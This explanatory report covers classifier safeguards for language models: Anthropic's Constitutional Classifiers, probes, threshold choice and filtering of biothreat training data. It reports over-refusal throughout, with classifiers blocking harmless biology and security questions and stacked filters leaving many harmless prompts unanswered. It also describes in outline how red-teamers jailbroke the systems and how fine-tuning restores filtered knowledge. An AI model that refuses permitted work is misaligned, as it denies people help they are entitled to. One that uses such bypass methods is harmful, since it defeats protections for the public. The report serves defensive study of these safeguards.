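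A "helpful-only" language model, one without the training that makes a chatbot refuse, then writes prompts for every class and both harmful and harmless answers to each prompt. Another model removes any refusals. Each text gets the label of the class it was written for. Labelling this way is cheap, but a label is wrong whenever the generating model doesn't follow its instructions, for example when it writes an evasive answer instead of a dangerous one.

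Next, the developers translate the examples, paraphrase them and reword them to resemble known jailbreaks, so that the classifier does not depend on one style. They also describe jailbreaking techniques to a model and ask it to invent new attacks. Finally, they add a large pool of harmless texts, including queries from contractors. This pool and the permitted classes serve the same purpose as the near-misses described above.

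The answer classifier has to work while Claude is still writing, so it gives a new score after every token. For an answer of T tokens with the label y, its loss is

L = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t = 1 to T of BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the score after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss for a single category given earlier. The next-token loss keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets the weight of that loss. Each of the T terms uses the label of the complete answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the opening words whether the rest will be harmful.

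A system cannot take back its decision to stop an answer, and the training gradually accounts for this. At first, p_t is the classifier's score at token t. Over the first three-quarters of training, it shifts towards the highest score so far. If the scores are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.30, the third eventually counts as 0.70. One high score in a harmless answer then raises the loss at every later token. Sharma and colleagues say that starting with the highest score would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the adjustments.

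In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. More training data and larger classifiers both improved detection. Developers can respond to a new danger by writing a rule, generating examples and retraining, without waiting for annotators, but someone has to notice the danger first.

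### Shortening long conversations

Some jailbreaks depend on many turns because the user approaches the harmful request gradually, but conversations with many turns make training data longer. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens the data by compressing each conversation into one message (M2S stands for "multi-turn to single-turn"). The method discards the chatbot's answers and arranges the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or lines of Python code.

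Kim assumes that a developer who starts with only the user's side of a jailbreak has to generate the chatbot's answers, with the model rereading the conversation at every turn. To catch an attack at any stage, the developer then trains the classifier on the first turn, the first two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. For ten turns, with 100 tokens in each message and each answer, generation takes 10,000 tokens and training takes 11,000. The compressed version needs one example of about 1,000 tokens, a 21-fold saving. The saving grows with the length of the conversation and reaches 41-fold at 20 turns.

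On Kim's 779 training conversations, which averaged 10.6 user turns, the token count fell 93-fold, from 15.7 million to 169,000. The reduction is larger than in the example mainly because the chatbot's answers were about eight times as long as the user's messages, by a rough calculation from Kim's totals. Nearly half of the reduction comes from not generating answers, so it would be about 50-fold for a developer who already has complete conversations, and perhaps ninefold for one who also trains on each conversation only once, without the partial versions.

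These are token counts, so little can be inferred from them about time or money. Kim reports about 30 minutes of training per configuration on A100s but does not give separate times for compressed and full conversations. The effect on detection is mixed. The table shows recall on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, for three 8-billion-parameter guard models.

| Model | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code |
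|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Only one of the nine compressed versions beat its own baseline. Qwen3Guard's recall also drops by 60 points when numbers replace the bullets, which is hard to explain if the model has learned to recognise harmful intent. Kim gives no false-positive rate for this benchmark, so the 93.8% could partly reflect a model that flags nearly everything. In a smaller test, which Kim ran only once, Llama Guard reached 98% recall with 1.1% to 2.2% false positives. The method also discards any sign that the chatbot has started to comply. A developer could try it with few resources, but should compare it with training on full conversations before relying on it.

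### What the money and time go on

Published figures for guard models do not support Pan and colleagues' objection about the computation needed for training, at least for a developer who starts from a model that someone else has trained. The table includes PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model that is separate from Kang and colleagues' POLY-GUARD test set. The table also includes an ordinary guard model that Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained at Meta for *Class-RAG*, as a baseline for a system that compares new texts with stored examples.

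| Model | Parameters | Training data and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | About 10,500 prompt-answer pairs; 500 steps on eight A100s |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | About 92,000 labelled examples |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 1.91 million examples in 17 languages |
| Class-RAG's baseline | 8 billion | 61,128 examples; under 3.5 GPU hours |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (from NVIDIA's Aegis line) and Qwen3Guard, as retrained by Kim | 8 billion | 779 conversations; about 30 minutes per configuration on A100s |
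| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | WildGuard's training set; 20 passes in batches of eight |

GLiGuard's training figures conflict, so they can't be used to estimate how much computing the training took. Twenty passes through its training set in batches of eight would take about 200,000 steps, but the paper also says that 10 warm-up steps were about 5% of training, which implies a total of only about 200 steps.

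Chen and colleagues give the clearest figure for training cost. Their run on eight A100 GPUs took less than half an hour if all eight worked throughout, and cost about $10 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU hour (one hour of work by one processor). The low cost did not obviously hurt the result, since the baseline had an AUPRC of 1.000 on test data of the same kind, but Chen and colleagues warn that models trained on this dataset can do poorly on data from elsewhere. At the same rate per example, even PolyGuard's 1.91 million examples would need about 110 GPU hours, or $330. Longer texts would cost more, and developers rarely train just once. Kim's experiments used about 50 GPU hours in total.

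Human labelling costs far more than the computing. If three annotators each spend one minute on each of the 61,128 texts and earn $20 an hour, the work takes about 3,060 hours and costs about $61,000, some 6,000 times as much as the computing. If one annotator spent only ten seconds on each text, labelling would still cost about $3,400. These wages and times are assumptions, but labelling would still cost more than the computing under any plausible alternative.

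Using models as annotators lowers the cost of labelling. If three models judged each text, as in Choi and colleagues' work, and each judgement took 1,000 tokens at an assumed $2 per million, the total would be about $370. Choi and colleagues say that their automated process costs much less than hiring specialists to build the dataset. They still had specialists label the 2,275 examples in their test set, where errors would do the most damage.

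Testing can become the largest expense once models write and label the data. Anthropic paid $95,000 to outsiders who tried to break its prototype, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). That sum excludes staff time for running the programme and reviewing 113 reports. A later public trial cost another $55,000 in prizes. Few developers will test this thoroughly, because few classifiers guard against chemical or biological weapons. Still, the first programme found that the system let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, a fault that no automated score for the classifier would have shown.

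Delay in retraining costs no money directly, but unsafe content gets through in the meantime. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical retraining cycle takes several days to weeks. They give no measurements, and they have an interest in a high figure because their own system can take in new examples within minutes to hours. The estimate is still plausible, since retraining includes collecting texts, labelling them and trying out several models. Half an hour of training is only 0.3% of a one-week cycle, so a faster processor would hardly shorten the wait. Having labelled examples of the new harm already available could shorten it by days.

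## Filtering prompts and outputs in use

An operator can filter a conversation at two points. The first check scores the prompt before the chatbot answers. The second scores the answer as the chatbot writes it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text. If that score rises above the threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

Sharma and colleagues estimated what each check contributes by replaying a tenth of the queries from their first testing programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude without classifiers. Checking the prompt reduced this to 2%, and checking the answer as well reduced it to 0.5%.

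### Judging an answer together with its prompt

An answer can be ambiguous without the question that prompted it. "Filter the mixture, then dry the crystals at a low temperature" could come from a lesson on growing sugar crystals or from instructions for making an explosive. If a classifier sees only the answer, any threshold strict enough to block the explosive instructions also blocks the lesson.

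Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had this weakness because the classifier that checked answers did not receive the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the second generation, which uses an "exchange classifier" instead. It scores the prompt first, then scores the growing answer together with the prompt, a few tokens at a time. The system stores its computation for the earlier text, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch of tokens.

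Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both designs. The paper counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be due to chance. If the two designs were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. It also checked answers with a larger model than the older design used, so some of the improvement may come from model size.

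Combining prompt and answer classifiers can also limit false alarms. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested small classifiers on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once. Without any classifier, the model refused 12.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest. Adding a prompt classifier left that rate unchanged, while adding an answer classifier raised it considerably. With the two scores merged under a single threshold, the rate was 15.6%.

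### Rare harm and small error rates

As with the self-harm prompts in the earlier example, most flags can be false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and the filter has a recall of 90%. It then catches 90 of them. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f, the precision is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges flagged | Precision |
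|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 90 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

The first two rates are stand-ins taken from Anthropic's published refusal figures. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured when they added their classifiers, and the 0.05% is the share of real queries that the second-generation classifiers flagged, including any flagged correctly. The base rate and the recall are invented.

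At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, improving recall barely raises precision. A filter that caught 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges would have a precision of 16.5% instead of 15%. An operator who wants trustworthy flags has to reduce false positives.

How much precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag. Declining to answer 500 harmless questions in a million may be acceptable if the filter also stops 90 dangerous answers. But if each exchange came from a different person, suspending every flagged user would punish between five and six innocent people for each guilty one.

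### What the two generations cost

The first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase that Sharma and colleagues say was not statistically significant.

Those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also trained a version on rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. The broader rules probably explain part of the difference. In the example above, that rate would produce about 17,400 false alarms and a precision of 0.5%.

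Anthropic published the second generation in January 2026. The table shows how Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with the older design and two intermediate ones. All four cover the same broad group of weapons.

| System | Computing, relative to the first-generation design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
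| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the first-generation design, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% is 0.8%. Opus 4.0 takes a lot of computing to run, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less.

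Anthropic also describes the change in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as a drop of 87%, but the first figure is an increase over an unguarded model and the second is a share of all traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the drop is closer to a third. The final system refuses slightly more than either intermediate design.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that began in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic but did not act on the scores. The rate counts every flag, correct or not, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

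The evidence on security is less precise than the evidence on cost. The final system had only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, so the 95% confidence interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the first-generation design's rate of 0.019. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions by the time it tested the final system. The paper's claim that this system is the most robust of the four may well be correct, but these counts aren't enough to establish it.

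### How a two-stage cascade saves computing

In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive classifier. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + q × c₂

In the two-stage system in the table, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The system is 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier, which leaves a factor of roughly two for the cascade.

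The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges because the second corrects most of these errors. Harmful exchanges that the first classifier misses are a more serious problem because the second never checks them. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 92% of those, the system's recall is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

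OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 is a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about a topic such as biology. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to obtain harmful information.

### Linear probes

In the two-stage system, the first classifier accounted for 77% of the cost because it ran on everything. In the final system, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe, which uses activations that Claude has to compute anyway. For the token at position t, the probe's score is

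p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations from all of Claude's layers, w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result, a logit, into a number between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

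A probe that scores each token separately reacts to isolated high values, so during training Anthropic averages the logits over 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 have −2, the average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4. The score falls from almost 1 for the single token to 0.2 for the group. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

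The training labels present a second problem. Each label applies to a complete exchange, but many harmful answers begin with a harmless introduction. The loss function for the first generation's answer classifier penalised a low score at every token of such an answer, including the introduction. For the probe, Anthropic gives each position the weight

weight at t = exp(z_t / τ) / sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all positions s

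where z_t is the averaged logit at position t and τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest logits. With τ = 1 and averaged logits of −2, −2 and 3 at three positions, the third has 98.7% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the introduction as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a system that stops an answer after one flag.

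When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the final system always consults a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 before deciding whether to refuse. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, a probe logit of 1 and a classifier logit of −3 give −0.8, or a score of 0.31. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from Anthropic's testing, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. The probe alone was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier at detecting attacks, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

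In the shadow deployment, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would therefore examine 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500. Almost all of the cost now comes from running the Haiku classifier on those 55,000 exchanges.

Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini that detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two thresholds. The system relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends prompts with scores in between to a language model. In the paper's tests, such a cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

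### Choosing and checking thresholds

Other classifiers' scores, like Perspective's, can differ greatly from the probability that a text is harmful. Suppose half of a classifier's training data was harmful and its scores match the frequencies in that data. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 9 to 10,000, or a probability of about 0.09%. Adjusting scores to match real frequencies is called calibration.

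Cunningham and colleagues use the word for the simpler procedure of choosing the threshold that flags a fixed share of ordinary conversations. They set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of chatbot logs that Sharma and colleagues also used. For a sample of 10,000 conversations, this means putting the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. With only ten flags, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The rate may also differ on other traffic. The exchange classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

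The best threshold also depends on the harm. If a false alarm costs F and a missed harmful text costs M, flagging a text with probability p of being harmful is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. The threshold is therefore

F / (F + M)

For mild profanity, an operator might consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad and set the threshold at 0.5. For instructions to make a chemical weapon, the operator might consider a miss 999 times worse than a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.001. Setting thresholds this way requires calibrated probabilities, and the operator has to judge how bad each mistake is because no test can determine that.

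Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2, and false alarms on unrelated prompts a weight of 50. Suppose one threshold misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of the security questions and 0.5% of the unrelated prompts. Its weighted errors add up to 50 + 20 + 25 = 95. A lower threshold might miss only 5% of attacks but flag 15% of the security questions and 1% of the unrelated prompts, for a total of 25 + 30 + 50 = 105. The first threshold is better by this measure, although it misses twice as many attacks, because unrelated prompts make up nearly all traffic and false alarms on them are weighted heavily.

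A threshold set on short texts can also fail on long ones. If a probe scores a text by its highest-scoring token, a longer text has more tokens that could cause a false alarm. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, one such design flagged 1.9% of short harmless prompts but 44% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The design they selected, which averages over short stretches of text before taking the highest value, flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

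### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Over-refusal means declining a request that the system should have answered. An overall refusal rate can hide it because the false alarms fall mostly on people who ask about dangerous subjects for their work or health. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. They deliberately accepted this imbalance by giving security questions a low weight when they set the probe's threshold.

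Some false alarms come from single words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process and reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words common in attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own model flagged none, so sensitivity to these words is avoidable.

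Adding filters usually increases refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted how many of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered, either because a filter blocked them or because the chatbot refused. The chatbot alone left 8% unanswered, compared with 26% when an 8-billion-parameter guard model was added and 56% with six safeguards stacked. The prompts closely resembled harmful ones, so these rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic.

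Legal questions pose the same difficulty, because someone who asks what counts as money laundering uses the same words as someone who wants help with it. A taxonomy can make this worse. MLCommons lists specialised advice as a hazard, so a classifier trained on that category may flag an ordinary answer about tenancy law.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but additional safeguards, according to its system card. That month, an online tester, seconds0, gave it 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 15 biology questions were blocked.

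Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The update, released in August, reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users can now ask about symptoms and laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, but the classifier still blocks much professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

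Another model can answer a question that a classifier blocks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check every request for four kinds of content: offensive cybersecurity, biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and some work on developing advanced language models. When a classifier fires, Anthropic's apps by default pass the request to a less capable Opus model and tell the user. False alarms therefore do less harm, which justifies a lower threshold in the formula above, but they are still a nuisance for people who need the stronger model. The checks also cover files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch.

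As of September 2026, Anthropic charges customers for requests blocked before any output in three of these four categories, because those three have the lowest false-positive rates. It does not charge for such requests in the fourth category, cybersecurity.

Anthropic has since loosened the cybersecurity rules. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, and that a probe followed by a language-model classifier enforces this rule. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of one benchmark that triggered the safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%. Fable 5.1, released in September, also allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card.

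Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and attributes part of the reduction to this change in the rules. Some of the reduction therefore comes from permitting work that the earlier rules prohibited, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at applying a given rule.

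## Filtering training data

No user is waiting for a training-data filter, so developers can use slow methods or screen the same text several times, as long as they can afford the computing. They can also tolerate many more false alarms than they could in a chat filter, which would be unusable if it blocked 8% of conversations. A developer who drops 8% of a web corpus can make up the loss with other text or by training on some of the remainder twice.

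Missed documents are a bigger concern because the same fact tends to appear in many documents. If 1,000 documents contain a dangerous fact and the filter removes 99% of them, the model is still trained on the remaining ten.

### A word list before the classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-data filter in unusual detail. The researchers wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Filters on prompts and answers offer little protection for these models, since a user who runs the model can remove them. The researchers measured harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind, using WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering.

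The first stage checks each document against a word list. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, and the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in such papers rather than in general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms, from "filoviruses" to much broader ones such as "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the corpus without further checks. In the main corpus, 91.58% of the roughly 410 million documents passed at this stage.

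The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from the encoder ModernBERT-Large. It processes only the documents that matched the word list and selects which to remove. The expert-labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore used a language model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added nearly 60,000 web documents labelled by Llama, for a training set of 198,184 documents.

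They set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the text used in the last stage of training. If the scores were true probabilities, this threshold would be right under the earlier formula, F / (F + M), for someone who considers a miss about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the main corpus.

### What the filtered models knew

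O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific text and more questions with answers. The table shows accuracy for an unfiltered model and four filtered ones.

| Filter on main corpus | Filter on last stage | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
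|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing scores 25%, but models can do better without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did about as well as chance.

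The general tests show no clear loss of ability. One filtered model gained seven points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason a biology filter would improve that, so differences of a point or two between these models could easily be noise.

Discarding every document that matched the word list suppressed the models' biothreat knowledge about as well as having the classifier review the matches. The classifier returned harmless documents to the corpus, which may have slightly improved the models' general scores.

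### Attempts to restore the knowledge

An attacker with the model's weights can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of the unwanted papers, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biothreat scores.

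This is strong evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, but their resistance to attack is modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at the $3 per GPU hour assumed earlier, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might cost more.

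Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien has written on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution.

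These models were also small and had no chat training, and the tests measured factual knowledge. The results don't show how much a filter would reduce a capable model's usefulness to someone planning an attack.

### What it costs to screen a corpus

Running a classifier with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Training a model with M parameters takes about 6M, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If the classifier reads a share s of the training text, the cost of screening relative to training is

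s × 2N / 6M = s × N / 3M

An 8-billion-parameter guard model that reads all the training data for a 70-billion-parameter model uses 8 / 210, or 3.8%, of the compute needed for training. If a word list first reduces the text to 8.4% of the corpus, the share falls to 0.3%. The table also includes an encoder the size of GLiGuard and gives the results in GPU hours for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, assuming the speed per GPU that O'Brien and colleagues achieved in training.

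| Classifier | Share of text it reads | Cost relative to training | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 100% | 3.8% | 80,000 |
| 8 billion parameters | 8.4% | 0.3% | 6,700 |
| 0.3 billion parameters | 100% | 0.14% | 3,000 |
| 0.3 billion parameters | 8.4% | 0.01% | 250 |

At $3 per hour, the first row comes to about $240,000 and the last to $750. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $6.3 million. By comparison, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter guard model that served as Class-RAG's baseline took less than 3.5 GPU hours. For a large corpus, running a classifier costs far more than training it, although Pan and colleagues object to the training cost.

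Filtering adds a larger percentage to training compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so using an 8-billion-parameter guard model to read all of Beam's training text would add about 11%.

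Operation counts can also understate how much GPU time filtering takes. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their two-stage filter added 0.83% to the operations needed for training, about two-thirds of it from using Llama models to label and rewrite examples. But the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model. Small classifiers often leave much of a GPU's capacity unused, and the word list runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for part of the time. However, a developer can reuse the filtered corpus for several models.

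Documents that match a word list are likely to be longer than average, since a long text has more chances to contain two listed terms. The 8.4% of documents that the classifier processes may therefore contain well over 8.4% of the tokens.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

If a history of a city includes one paragraph about a cholera epidemic, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole history, while a token filter can remove just that paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two approaches by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

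They first labelled each token using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations down into features, many of which people can describe in words. They selected 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these were strongly active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activation, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

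This method took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so its labels were used to train a linear probe on a small language model that reads text in both directions. Reading in both directions helps because the words after "virus" can show whether it means a disease or malicious software. The probe reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With masking, the model can read the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

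The largest model trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the smallest model in the series used about 1/870 of the largest model's computing, so no unfiltered model was weak enough for a direct comparison.

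Other results favour token filtering. In models with 521 million parameters, it reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly below the unfiltered model on biology. An attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data to bring the model with token removal back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text as to do the same for a model treated with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge after training. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much data as the RMU model.

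Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. Despite its lack of medical knowledge, the model trained with token removal declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that models with token removal learn to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which would be enough to refuse all medical questions but not to apply finer rules. Consistent with this, the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

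Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a small share of the classifier's labels. A lower threshold can compensate by removing more of the unwanted text, but it also removes more useful text, and the model then needs more training to recover.

### What developers say they filter

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they report that accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, without a loss of useful abilities. An unofficial summary of the post says accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. If random guessing scores 25%, the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7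 percentage points to 5.8, a drop of a third but less than three points.

Developers rarely give such figures for the models they release. O'Brien and colleagues found that several recent reports from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what and how much the company had removed, or how it had checked the result.

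Reflection gives somewhat more detail about filtering Beam's data. It removed duplicates, sexually explicit and other "not safe for work" content, and sensitive personal information from 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. It plans to add filters for individual harms. Beam correctly answered 52% of the text-only questions on a test of practical virology, where human experts scored 21%, so it evidently learned much of the kind of knowledge that *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove. Reflection still rates the biological risk as limited because it judges that Beam adds little to what comparable open models already offer.

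### Fine-tuning data

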